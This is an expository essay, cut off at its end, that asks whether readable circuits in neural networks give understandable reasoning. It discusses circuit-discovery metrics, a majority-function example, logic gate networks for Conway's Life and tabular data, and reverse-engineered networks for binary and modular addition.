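# Do readable circuits in neural networks give readable reasoning?

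## What is a circuit, and what would count as understanding it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies the computations inside a trained neural network, not only its outputs. Programmers write the procedure that trains a network but not the rules the network ends up following, so researchers must work those out afterwards. Much of this work is a search for circuits, which are parts of a network that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. One hope is that circuits will help with oversight, the checking by people, or by tools they trust, of what an AI system will do and why. Testing alone is not enough for oversight because behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. How much a circuit helps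 with what testing misses depends on what a person gains by reading it.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network turns its input, such as an image or a passage of text, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function, often ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final outputs are mostly right, but it doesn't require an activation to stand for something people have a word for.

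In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in InceptionV1, an image-classifying network, that activate on curved lines at one particular angle. The same network contains a neuron that activates on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Because some neurons are polysemantic, researchers often study directions in activation space instead, which are weighted combinations of many neurons' activations. A feature is any quantity inside the network that researchers treat as one meaningful variable, whether a neuron or a direction. By Barez and colleagues' criteria, a feature's activation should predict that some concept is present, and changing the activation should change the behaviour connected with that concept.

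A circuit is a part of a network's computation that researchers say produces one behaviour, described as components and the connections between them. For example, InceptionV1 has a small circuit for cars. One neuron combines earlier features for windows, at the top of the patch of image it covers, with features for wheels at the bottom. The window and wheel features are intermediate steps, which are values computed between input and output that later parts depend on. Circuits in language models usually have larger components: attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons, which are blocks of neurons that transform the information at each position.

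To find a circuit, researchers first choose a task. In a standard one, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers then ablate components or connections by replacing an activation with zero, its average or its value on another input, and measure how much the output changes. They prune the parts whose ablation changes the output little. Automatic Circuit Discovery, one of the methods that Barez and colleagues describe, works backwards from the output and tests one connection at a time. Faster methods estimate the effects of all connections at once and keep the connections with the largest estimates.

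The usual test runs the circuit with everything outside it ablated. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the common score as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over a wrong one, G is the full model, C is the circuit alone and ∅ is the model with the circuit's components ablated too. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model's output on the task, and 0 means that it does no better than the ablated baseline. Researchers generally look for the smallest circuit that reaches about 0.8.

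### Decodable, understandable, faithful

Someone who presents a circuit may be claiming that it is decodable, understandable or faithful. A circuit is decodable when a reader can state each step exactly and follow the steps from input to output. It is understandable when a reader can explain why those steps produce the behaviour and can predict the output on new inputs without executing every step. It is faithful when it matches the full model's computation, and not only the model's outputs.

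The literature often conflates finding a circuit with understanding the algorithm it implements. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the translation of a network's inner computations into "human-understandable algorithms", and defines circuits as the minimal subgraphs responsible for a task. On a quick reading, these definitions can suggest that finding the subgraph also reveals the algorithm. *ADAG* (2026), which presents an automated system for tracing and describing circuits, leaves open whether the traced steps correspond to an algorithm that a human can interpret, and whether one can generalise from the circuit to other outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise separates decomposing a network, describing what the parts do and validating the descriptions. That seems safer, since completing any one of these tasks still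 leaves the others to be done.

Another problem is that researchers call the score above a faithfulness score, although it compares only outputs. It is closer to a measure of task performance, or how well the circuit produces the right answers when run alone. Rai and colleagues show how a researcher who saw only high scores could mistake two mechanisms for one. They mixed addition examples with examples that ask which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. But a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and one found on the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the model apparently handles the two tasks in different ways. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% appeared in both of the single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition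 circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

Readers can also accept an explanation too easily because it is clear. Barez and colleagues complain of a gap between faithfulness and understandability, since researchers often show that people find an explanation clear but give less attention to whether it matches the model. A clear explanation is of little use to an overseer if it describes the wrong computation.

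### What kind of understanding?

"Understanding" a model can also mean several things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Simulatability applies to the whole model and requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Decomposability applies to the model's parts and requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree means "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency applies to the learning algorithm. For example, training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there is no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

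Simulatability is close to decodability with a time limit. Under that limit, Lipton points out, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though each rule is easy to read. He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to make one prediction. A person can follow a single path through an enormous tree in a minute without knowing what the tree does elsewhere. Decomposability is weak in a different way, because an intuitive reading of one part can depend on the rest. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination looks easy to read, but its sign may depend on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Algorithmic transparency, though desirable, would not show what a particular trained circuit computes.

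Understanding a calculation, in the sense defined above, requires a reason that lets the reader skip steps. The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing system help clarify what such a reason is about. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of University of Edinburgh course notes, gives his example of a cash register. The computational level describes what the system computes and for what purpose, which for the cash register is the theory of addition, with rules such as commutativity. The algorithmic level describes the representations and procedure the system uses. The cash register adds the least significant digits first and carries when a sum exceeds nine. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure, in this case wires and transistors.

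An earlier version of the scheme, by Marr and Poggio in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, which they called "nearly independent". The levels are not fully independent because, although the problem determines what a system should compute, the choice of algorithm also depends on the mechanisms available. A procedure that looks odd may therefore suit the hardware it runs on. Neural networks make the scheme harder to apply. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they blur the line between algorithm and implementation, since the same weights are both the parts and the procedure. Still, the levels separate what function a circuit computes from how it computes it, which people easily confuse.

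### The majority of three bits

A very small circuit is enough to show the difference. Take three bits a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and suppose that the output should be 1 when at least two of them are 1. This is the majority function. Digital electronics uses it for the carry when a machine adds three bits, as *Eigenlogic in the spirit of George Boole* (2015) mentions. Here is another way to write it:

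a XOR ((a XOR b) AND (a XOR c)).

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ, and AND gives 1 when both are 1. Call the intermediate steps p, q and r.

| a | b | c | p = a XOR b | q = a XOR c | r = p AND q | output = a XOR r | at least two are 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
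| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns agree in every row, so the formula is correct. The circuit is also completely decodable. But most people seeing it for the first time would struggle to say why it works, or why the input *a* has a special role in a function that treats its three inputs alike.

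The value r is 1 exactly when b and c both differ from a, so we can name it *a is outvoted*. With that name, the last step is "flip a if it is outvoted", and we can explain why it works in two sentences. If b and c both differ from a, they agree with each other, so the majority is the opposite of a. If at least one of them agrees with a, a is already the majority.

The gates are unchanged, but the reader can now predict the effect of damage more easily than from the bare formula. Olah and colleagues regard this as something a person who understands a circuit should be able to do. If r is permanently set to 0, the circuit outputs a, so it should fail only in the rows where a is outvoted. It does fail in exactly those rows, which are 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 0. The reader can also see that the special place of a is arbitrary, because any of the three bits could have served as the one to flip.

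One reason to build majority this way is that it uses fewer AND gates. The textbook formula, "a and b, or a and c, or b and c", needs three ANDs as written, while this construction needs one. *The Role of Multiplicative Complexity in Compiling Low T-count Oracle Circuits* (Meuli, Soeken and colleagues, 2019) uses the same construction, with the second bit as the one to flip, in designs for quantum computers, where AND gates take far more resources than XOR gates. An engineer who knew only the computational level would find the design arbitrary, because the reason for it depends on the hardware.

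The example also separates faithfulness from the other two claims. A neural network could compute majority by counting. Let s be a + b + c; then ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2) equals 0 when s is 0 or 1, and 1 when s is 2 or 3. This takes two neurons and a subtraction, and it flips no bits. Someone who offered the XOR circuit as an account of that network would have a decodable circuit, a good explanation of that circuit and perfect task performance on all eight inputs, but would be wrong about how the network works. The truth table cannot show which algorithm the network uses, because it describes the function only at the computational level.

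Next, make the XOR circuit worse. Between r and the output, insert two gates:

u = r XOR b, then v = u XOR b,

and let the output be a XOR v. Applying XOR with the same bit twice restores the original value, so v equals r in every row and the circuit still computes majority. It also remains decodable, since each of its six gates has an exact meaning and anyone can trace an input through to the right answer. The explanation has suffered, though. The step u is 1 when exactly one of "a is outvoted" and "b is 1" holds, which corresponds to nothing in the idea of a vote. A reader who goes gate by gate must account for b entering twice more, and the correct account is that these two entries make no difference.

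Ablation alone does not clear this up. If we cut the connection from b to the first added gate, so that the gate receives 0 instead, the output is wrong in all four rows where b is 1. Cutting only the connection from b to the second added gate makes the same four rows wrong, but cutting both connections makes none wrong. A pruning method that tests one connection at a time would therefore keep both, and by its measure each would look twice as important as the AND gate, because removing that gate makes only two rows wrong.

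With six gates, a line of algebra fixes the problem, but that isn't guaranteed in general. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that circuits are not unique unless we require them to be minimal, because we can add a variable that doesn't affect the output and the circuit will still match the model. The paper drops that requirement because finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable.

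### Badly described, or beyond short description?

The majority circuit seemed strange only because it lacked a name, and something similar has happened with real networks. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that activate on fine-grained texture on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. They came to think that the neurons help to find the edges of objects, particularly against an out-of-focus background, and in retrospect called them simple and elegant. In their experience, neurons that look mysterious usually have a simple explanation. That is encouraging, but they had spent thousands of hours on early vision models, and they also reported polysemantic neurons that had no single simple explanation.

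Better names can't always help, either. A function of ten bits has a truth table of 1,024 rows, so there are 2^1024 such functions. In any given language, there are fewer than 2^1000 descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one in sixteen million of these functions has a description at least 25 bits shorter than its truth table. Yet every one of them has a circuit of AND, XOR and NOT gates whose steps are as easy to state as those in the majority example. For nearly all of these circuits, no phrase like "a is outvoted" exists.

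Trained networks learn from structured data, so the functions they compute are not random, and the structure may carry over into their circuits. How far it does is an empirical question, and there are reasons for doubt. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may represent concepts for which humans have no words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* reports that some advocates of neural networks as models of the mind have argued that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation either. Someone who cannot name what a gate does cannot tell from that failure alone whether a better description exists. The same uncertainty applies to any circuit with plain steps and strange logic, whether it is a few gates from a network trained to consist of them or a piece of a language model. Its logic may have a short description that nobody has found, or it may have none.

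## Are networks built from logic gates easier to understand?

In an ordinary neural network, researchers have to search for a circuit, and they may settle on the wrong one. After training, a logic gate network consists entirely of two-input gates such as AND and XOR, so the whole network is a decodable circuit and no search is needed. If readable steps were enough for understanding, these networks should be among the easiest to understand.

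### How training chooses the gates

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method mainly for speed. One of the paper's networks classifies more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core.

Each unit takes two inputs from the previous layer. A pseudo-random procedure picks these connections before training, and they never change. Training only decides which logic gate each unit uses. A two-input gate gives an output of 0 or 1 for each of four input pairs, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible gates. Besides AND, OR and XOR, these include gates that copy or negate one input and ignore the other, a gate that always outputs 0, and a gate that always outputs 1.

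Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, reduces error through many small adjustments, so it can't switch a gate directly from AND to XOR. Petersen and colleagues therefore let the network use values between 0 and 1 during training, and replace each gate with a formula that gives the same output when the inputs are 0 or 1. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. If a and b were the probabilities of two independent events, these would be the probabilities that both happen, that at least one happens and that exactly one happens.

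Each unit also starts out as a blend of all 16 gates. It holds 16 adjustable numbers, w₀ to w₁₅, which become probabilities through the softmax function:

pᵢ = e^(wᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ).

The unit's output is the average Σᵢ pᵢ fᵢ(a, b), where fᵢ is the formula for gate i.

Suppose a unit is 70% AND and 30% XOR, and it receives a = 0.9 and b = 0.8. AND gives 0.72 and XOR gives 0.26, so the output is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.582. The derivative of the output with respect to wᵢ is pᵢ(fᵢ − output), which is about +0.097 for AND and −0.097 for XOR. If a higher output would reduce the error, the next adjustment makes AND more likely and XOR less likely. Over many examples, most units settle almost entirely on one gate. When training ends, each unit keeps its most probable gate and drops the other 15. On the digits, Petersen and colleagues found that this final choice changed accuracy by less than 0.1%.

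### Life and the checkerboard

In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues at Google trained networks of logic gates to run cellular automata. These are grids of cells in which every cell repeatedly updates by the same rule, based on its own state and its neighbours' states.

One of their targets was Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell is alive (1) or dead (0) and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Wolfram Science's *Game of Life* gives an even shorter version, in which a cell will be alive at the next step if the sum of the cell and its neighbours is 3, or if the sum is 4 and the cell is alive now.

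Miotti and colleagues trained the network on all 512 possible settings of the nine bits. It learned the rule perfectly, and on a larger grid it produced the gliders and stable blocks familiar from the Game of Life. Although the rule can be stated in one sentence, the network used many gates to compute it. Of its 3,199 gates, 336 were active, meaning that they did something other than copy one input. The layer sizes in the paper add up to 2,415, so the share of active gates is less certain than their number.

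Their other well-known circuit is much smaller. They trained a network to turn a random 16-by-16 grid into a checkerboard in 20 steps, and scored only the final picture. The trained circuit had 22 active gates, and five remained after they pruned those with no connection to the output. Those five also produced the checkerboard on a grid four times larger, and restored the pattern after the researchers switched a block of cells off and back on.

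Anyone can learn to trace five gates, but the gates give only the rule for one cell at one step. Explaining why a checkerboard forms from noise, or repairs itself, takes a further argument about what happens when hundreds of cells apply the rule repeatedly. Similarly, few people who hear the rule of the Game of Life for the first time would predict gliders. The checkerboard also spread from the bottom left to the top right, although Miotti and colleagues had built in no preferred direction. That direction may be as arbitrary as the choice of which bit to flip in the majority circuit.

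Miotti and colleagues suggest that more complex targets need larger circuits, because a lizard shape took 577 active gates and a grid of coloured stripes took 465. The Life circuit fits this poorly, since its rule is very short but its gate count is much closer to that of the stripes than to that of the checkerboard. Pruning might also reduce these counts, as it removed 17 of the checkerboard's 22 gates.

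### Life in 26 gates

Someone who knows the rule can build a far smaller circuit for Life by hand, because the rule is mostly addition. A full adder takes three bits and outputs the two binary digits of their sum. The ones digit is the XOR of all three bits, and the twos digit is their majority. With the XOR construction for majority, the circuits for the two digits can share a gate, so a full adder needs five gates. A half adder adds two bits using one XOR and one AND.

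1. Add the eight neighbours in groups of three, three and two. This takes 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 gates and gives three ones digits and three twos digits.
2. Add the three ones digits with another full adder, for five more gates. This gives the ones digit of the whole neighbour count, and a fourth twos digit.
3. Check that exactly one of the four twos digits is 1, which is the case when the count is 2 or 3. This takes seven gates: a full adder for three of the digits, an XOR of its ones digit with the fourth, and a gate that requires the XOR to be 1 and the adder's twos digit to be 0.
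4. OR the centre cell with the ones digit of the count, and AND the result with the check from step 3. If the count is 3, the ones digit is already 1. If the count is 2, only a live centre cell will do.

The total is 26 gates, and there may be circuits that need fewer. The learned circuit is about 13 times larger, but this comparison exaggerates the difference a little. Steps 1 to 4 don't count negations, while Miotti and colleagues leave out only the gates that copy an input. They also don't report pruning the Life circuit. If pruning shrank it in the same proportion as the checkerboard circuit, about 76 gates would remain, but the proportion could be different.

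The smaller circuit is also easier to follow, largely regardless of its size, because its intermediate values are digits of a count. A reader who knows binary addition can treat each adder as one step and ignore the gates inside it. Step 4 is less obvious at first because it combines the centre cell with a digit of the neighbour count, but it can be explained in two sentences.

### Where the extra gates come from

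Some of the surplus comes from the wiring. A gate can use only the two values it receives, so a value used in a later layer must pass through every layer in between. In a four-layer network for small colour photographs, Petersen and colleagues found many gates in the second and third layers that only copied or negated one input. Random wiring can also leave gates unused. If every gate drew its two inputs at random from an equally wide layer before it, about e^(−2), or 13.5%, of the gates in that earlier layer would feed nothing.

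Training also doesn't penalize unnecessary gates. For the Game of Life, the training error is the sum of squared differences between the predicted and correct cells, regardless of the number of gates. A 26-gate circuit and a 336-gate circuit each have zero error if they are always right. Two negations in a row, or other gates that cancel each other out, don't increase the error.

Other gates are arbitrary because some combinations of inputs never reach them. Suppose that one unit computes u = a AND b, another computes v = a OR b, and a third takes u and v as its inputs. The third unit never receives u = 1 with v = 0, because whenever a and b are both 1, a OR b is also 1. Its output for that pair makes no difference, so each of the 16 gates behaves the same as one other gate in that position. For example, "u XOR v" and "v but not u" both give a XOR b. Training may settle on either, and a reader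 won't find a reason for the choice. In the same position, "u OR v" would count as an active gate even though it only copies v.

This freedom is harmless when a combination is impossible. But a combination that is only missing from the training data may turn up later, and then the arbitrary choice determines what the network does. The Life network doesn't have this problem because its training covered all 512 neighbourhoods. A network for photographs is trained on only a tiny fraction of possible images, so a reader can't dismiss one of its gates as arbitrary just because changing it doesn't affect any training example.

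### What minimisation removes

Engineers have long simplified circuits before building them, a process called logic minimisation. They delete gates with no path to the output, replace gates whose value never changes with a constant, cancel double negations, merge gates that compute the same thing, and choose simpler gates where some inputs can never occur. These steps would make a learned circuit easier to read without changing what it does.

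For very small functions, people have found the minimum number of gates. In 2005 Donald Knuth determined it for every function of five bits, counting two-input gates but not negations, as cp4space's *4-input 2-output Boolean circuits* (2020) recounts. If negations are ignored, every one of the 16 two-input gates that uses both its inputs is a version of AND or XOR.

Nine bits are too many for this approach, because there are 2^512 possible functions of nine bits. In *Constructing Boolean circuits for non-totalistic rules*, a thread on a cellular automata forum, apg (2017) calls an exhaustive search infeasible. For rules like Life, apg reduced much of the problem to a function of four bits. There are only 65,536 such functions, and none needs more than seven gates. But the reduction requires knowing that the rule depends only on the centre cell and the number of live neighbours, which is most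 of the explanation that someone studying 336 unlabelled gates is trying to find.

A shorter formula can also be harder to follow. *Rule 110 and Karnaugh Maps*, a worked exercise in minimisation, treats an automaton in which each cell depends on its left neighbour L, itself C and its right neighbour R. One way to state the rule is that the output is 1 when C and R differ, and also when L is 0 while C and R are both 1. The exercise arrives at something shorter:

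(C XOR R) OR (C AND NOT L).

The second part no longer mentions R, so it also covers the case where L is 0, C is 1 and R is 0, which the first part already covers. The overlap is harmless and saves an operation, but the second part no longer picks out the one case for which the formula needs it. The exercise describes the result as counterintuitive and checks it with a truth table. In larger circuits, a minimiser may share gates between parts that a person would keep separate, making an adder, for example, hard to recognise.

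### Size and labels

Gate networks are attractive for interpretability because, in principle, someone with enough time could account for every part. Explanations of ordinary networks usually predict behavior that differs somewhat from what the network does, and the difference may come from further computation that the explanation misses. A gate network leaves no such difference, and the hope of accounting for every part looks reasonable for the five-gate checkerboard.

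Networks built from logic gates can be too large to understand one gate at a time. The most accurate digit network that Petersen and colleagues trained has 384,000 gates, and their largest network has 5.12 million. A person reading one gate per second without a break would need more than four days for the first and about two months for the second, and would probably forget the early gates before finishing. Readers would have to find and describe larger units instead, much as they do with ordinary networks. Once they had found meaningful units, the sparse and exact connections between gates should still make it easier to work out how one unit affects another.

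Wentworth doubts that the formalism helps even in small models. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* starts from a textbook causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The mathematics doesn't use the words that make this diagram seem easy to interpret. The same model could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Replacing the words with random strings removes most of the model's clarity without changing its content. Wentworth argues that interpreting a model means connecting its internal quantities to things in the world, and that this task is the same for a node in a logical model as for a neuron.

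A commenter on Wentworth's post accepts the main point but thinks the title goes too far. In the commenter's example, a model with 5 unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem. But if the models have a trillion and a quadrillion unlabelled parameters, nobody can interpret either, and it would be misleading to recommend the smaller one as more interpretable.

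The Life example suggests that Wentworth and the commenter are both right. The 26-gate circuit is hard to follow without the names "ones digit" and "twos digit", which explain what its XORs and ANDs compute. But a patient reader could plausibly recover the adders from 26 unnamed gates, and would have a much harder time with 336. Exact gates also make a proposed name easy to test. To find out whether a gate in the Life circuit computes the ones digit of the neighbour count, a reader can check whether the two match on all 512 neighbourhoods. A reader could run the same test on an ordinary network with nine inputs, but that network's activations come in degrees, so the reader would also have to decide how close the match must be.

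### Rules from tables of data

Labels are easier to find when the inputs already have names, as they do in medical or customer records. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (Yue and Jha, 2024) presents gate networks designed for such data. The first layer turns each measurement into yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a blood value exceeds a threshold. Gates then combine the conditions, and each output of the last layer gives a point to one or more classes. The network predicts the class with the most points. Training adjusts the thresholds, the wiring and the gates, and an algebra program simplifies the resulting expressions.

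Over 20 datasets, these networks had the best average rank for accuracy among eight methods. Decision trees were smaller on average but ranked last for accuracy. Yue and Jha call their networks interpretable "by nature" and print several as diagrams. One network sorts cirrhosis patients into three classes using 10 of the 15 features, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for each class) of 59.3%.

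Some of Yue and Jha's design choices suit training better than reading. By default, training picks each unit's gate from only eight of the 16, which they selected partly because gradients flow through them well. The eight don't include "if A, then B", perhaps the most natural form of rule for a person. A network can still express it as A NAND (A NAND B), where NAND gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. A good simplifier will turn this back into an if-then rule, but someone reading the raw gates would have to work it out.

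Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, tried to narrow the gap in accuracy that remains on some datasets. They trained an ordinary network, the teacher, and then trained a gate network to match both the correct answers and the probabilities the teacher assigned to each class. On a liver-disease dataset, their best variant raised balanced accuracy from 59.38% to 74.93%, compared with 79.30% for the teacher. Gains on other datasets were often small, and on one there were none.

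The results give little support for reading the student as an explanation of the teacher. On letter recognition, the best student reached 75.46% accuracy and the teacher 97.00%, so they must disagree on many examples. On a heart-disease dataset the student was more accurate than the teacher, so there too it computes something different. Suh and Jha don't train the student to follow the teacher's intermediate steps. They discard the teacher after training and offer the student as a model to use on its own.

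Suh and Jha give an example of how someone might read a student network. Their network for hepatitis C uses four of 12 features and has a balanced accuracy of 93.63%. For one patient with the disease, it gave 8 points to "disease" and 7 to "healthy". They traced the points for disease back to five conditions. Alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme in the blood, was above 40.16 and above 40.62. Aspartate aminotransferase was at or below 55.70 and at or below 55.09. Gamma-glutamyl transferase was at or below 36.22. They summarise these as three conditions, one for each enzyme.

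Every step can be decoded, and the named inputs make the circuit much easier to follow than the Life circuit. Still, two of the five conditions follow from two others, so the near-duplicate thresholds can matter only for patients whose values fall in the narrow gaps between them. The summary also leaves out the 7 points on the other side. Because the margin is only one point, a doctor would want to know what produced those 7 points and which small change in a blood value would have reversed the verdict. The doctor might also ask why low values of two liver enzymes count towards disease, when liver damage usually raises them. There may be a good statistical reason in the data, but the doctor couldn't find it by reading the gates.

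Suh and Jha conclude that such networks make the result interpretable for each patient. Neither they nor Yue and Jha report asking a doctor or anyone else to use one of the diagrams to predict the network's decision about a new patient.

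## What do small networks look like when fully taken apart?

Ordinary neural networks aren't made of gates, so a reader has only weights and activations to work from. If the network is small enough, one person can examine them all. Several researchers have done this for networks trained on arithmetic and similar tasks. They knew exactly what function each network should compute, but the steps it used often surprised them.

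### Binary addition without carrying

In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, Primozic (2023) trained networks to add two eight-bit numbers. Each network receives 16 inputs, one for each bit, with −1 standing for 0 and +1 for 1. It outputs the eight bits of the sum in the same form. Sums above 255 wrap around, so 255 + 1 gives 0.

Primozic expected the neurons to act as logic gates and form a chain of full adders like those in the 26-gate Life circuit, with each adder passing its carry to the next. Adding 1 to 11111111 sends a carry through every position, so Primozic thought the network might need at least eight layers. Three were enough, with 12, 10 and 8 neurons and 422 parameters in total. Some of these small networks got all 32,385 tested pairs of numbers right, about half of the 65,536 possible ordered pairs.

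The weights made no sense at first, but many were close to round values such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Primozic repeatedly rounded these during training and let the network recover its accuracy each time. A pattern then emerged in the first layer, where the weights roughly double from one bit to the next in the same way for both numbers. A digital-to-analogue converter, which turns a stored sound file into a voltage, combines bits in the same way.

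For three-bit numbers, the weights are 4, 2 and 1. A bit of 1 adds its weight to the neuron's total, and a bit of 0 subtracts it. The number 3 is 011, so it contributes −4 + 2 + 1 = −1. The number 5 is 101, so it contributes 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. The total is therefore 2, as it is for 2 and 6 and every other pair that adds up to 8. In general, the total for A and B is 2(A + B) − 14, which depends only on their sum, so the neuron adds the numbers without carrying.

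The network still has to turn the sum back into binary digits. As we count upwards, the ones digit repeats every 2 numbers, the twos digit every 4 and the fours digit every 8, so a wave with the right period can pick out each digit. For example,

−sin(2π(S + ½)/8)

is positive when the fours digit of S is 1 and negative when it is 0. For S = 5, or 101 in binary, it equals 0.92. For S = 8, or 1000, it equals −0.38. The first-layer neurons that Primozic plotted produced waves with periods of 4, 8 and 32. Later layers combine the waves and flatten their peaks, which brings the outputs close to −1 or +1. Wrapping needs no extra step, because the network simply has no output for a ninth digit.

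Primozic's choice of activation function partly explains the waves. The first layer used a custom function shaped like one period of a flattened sine wave. Primozic had designed it so that a single neuron could compute any two-input logic gate, including XOR, but the trained network used it as a wave. When Primozic replaced it with a true sine, the network found much the same solution. ReLU neurons, which don't produce waves on their own, might have led to a different one.

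Some of the weights still look odd. In six of the 12 first-layer neurons, one bit of the first number has a weight near +1 or −1, and the matching bit of the second number has a weight near the opposite value, so these neurons don't compute a plain sum. But if the activation function were a wave that repeats every four units, changing a weight from +1 to −1 would shift the total by half a period, whichever value the bit had. This would only turn the wave upside down, and a later weight could turn it back. If the actual function is close enough to such a wave, the weight's sign is arbitrary.

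Primozic also noticed that the network had combined three waves,

−sin(x/2) + sin(x/4) − sin(x/6),

into something close to sin(x/2 + π), and wondered whether this was a coincidence. Shifting a sine by π reverses its sign, so sin(x/2 + π) is exactly −sin(x/2), which is already in the sum. The other two waves only move the result away from it. They may have some other use, or training may have left them in because the output was accurate enough.

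### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer, the type of network used for language models, that adds modulo 113. It has one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

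Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles. Choose a whole number k, called a frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Place a and b on a circle by computing cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
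4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store, so this step is just a weighted sum.

Suppose a = 100 and b = 50. The right answer is 150 − 113 = 37. At frequency 14, each unit moves a number 14/113 of a turn around the circle. Ignoring complete turns, 100 lands at 44/113 of a turn and 50 at 22/113, so their angles add up to 66/113. The number 37 also lands at 66/113 and scores 1. But 29 lands at 67/113, only about three degrees away, and scores 0.998. One frequency barely separates the right answer from a wrong one, so the network needs several and uses 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

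| Frequency | Score for 37 | Score for 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The trained network weights the frequencies somewhat unequally, but the principle is the same.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that scores of this form explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. A formula with a single frequency fitted the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the error by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the error sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output was apparently noise.

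The choice of frequencies still looks arbitrary. Because 113 is prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so no single frequency is better than the rest. But a reader who knows the algorithm doesn't need to know why the network uses 14 in particular, only that it needs a few frequencies that rule out different wrong answers.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this algorithm the clock and argue that a slightly different network uses another algorithm. Step 2 of the clock multiplies quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b. Attention heads can do this because they compute a weight for each position and multiply that position's contents by it. Zhong and colleagues trained a network with fixed, equal attention weights. It still learned modular addition, even though it could only add the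 two positions together before its neurons acted on them.

In their explanation, the network uses the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and the midpoint between 1 and 1 is at 1 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the same straight line through the centre. The same is true of any pairs that share a sum, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in.

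In symbols, with w now equal to 2πk/p for a modulus p, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

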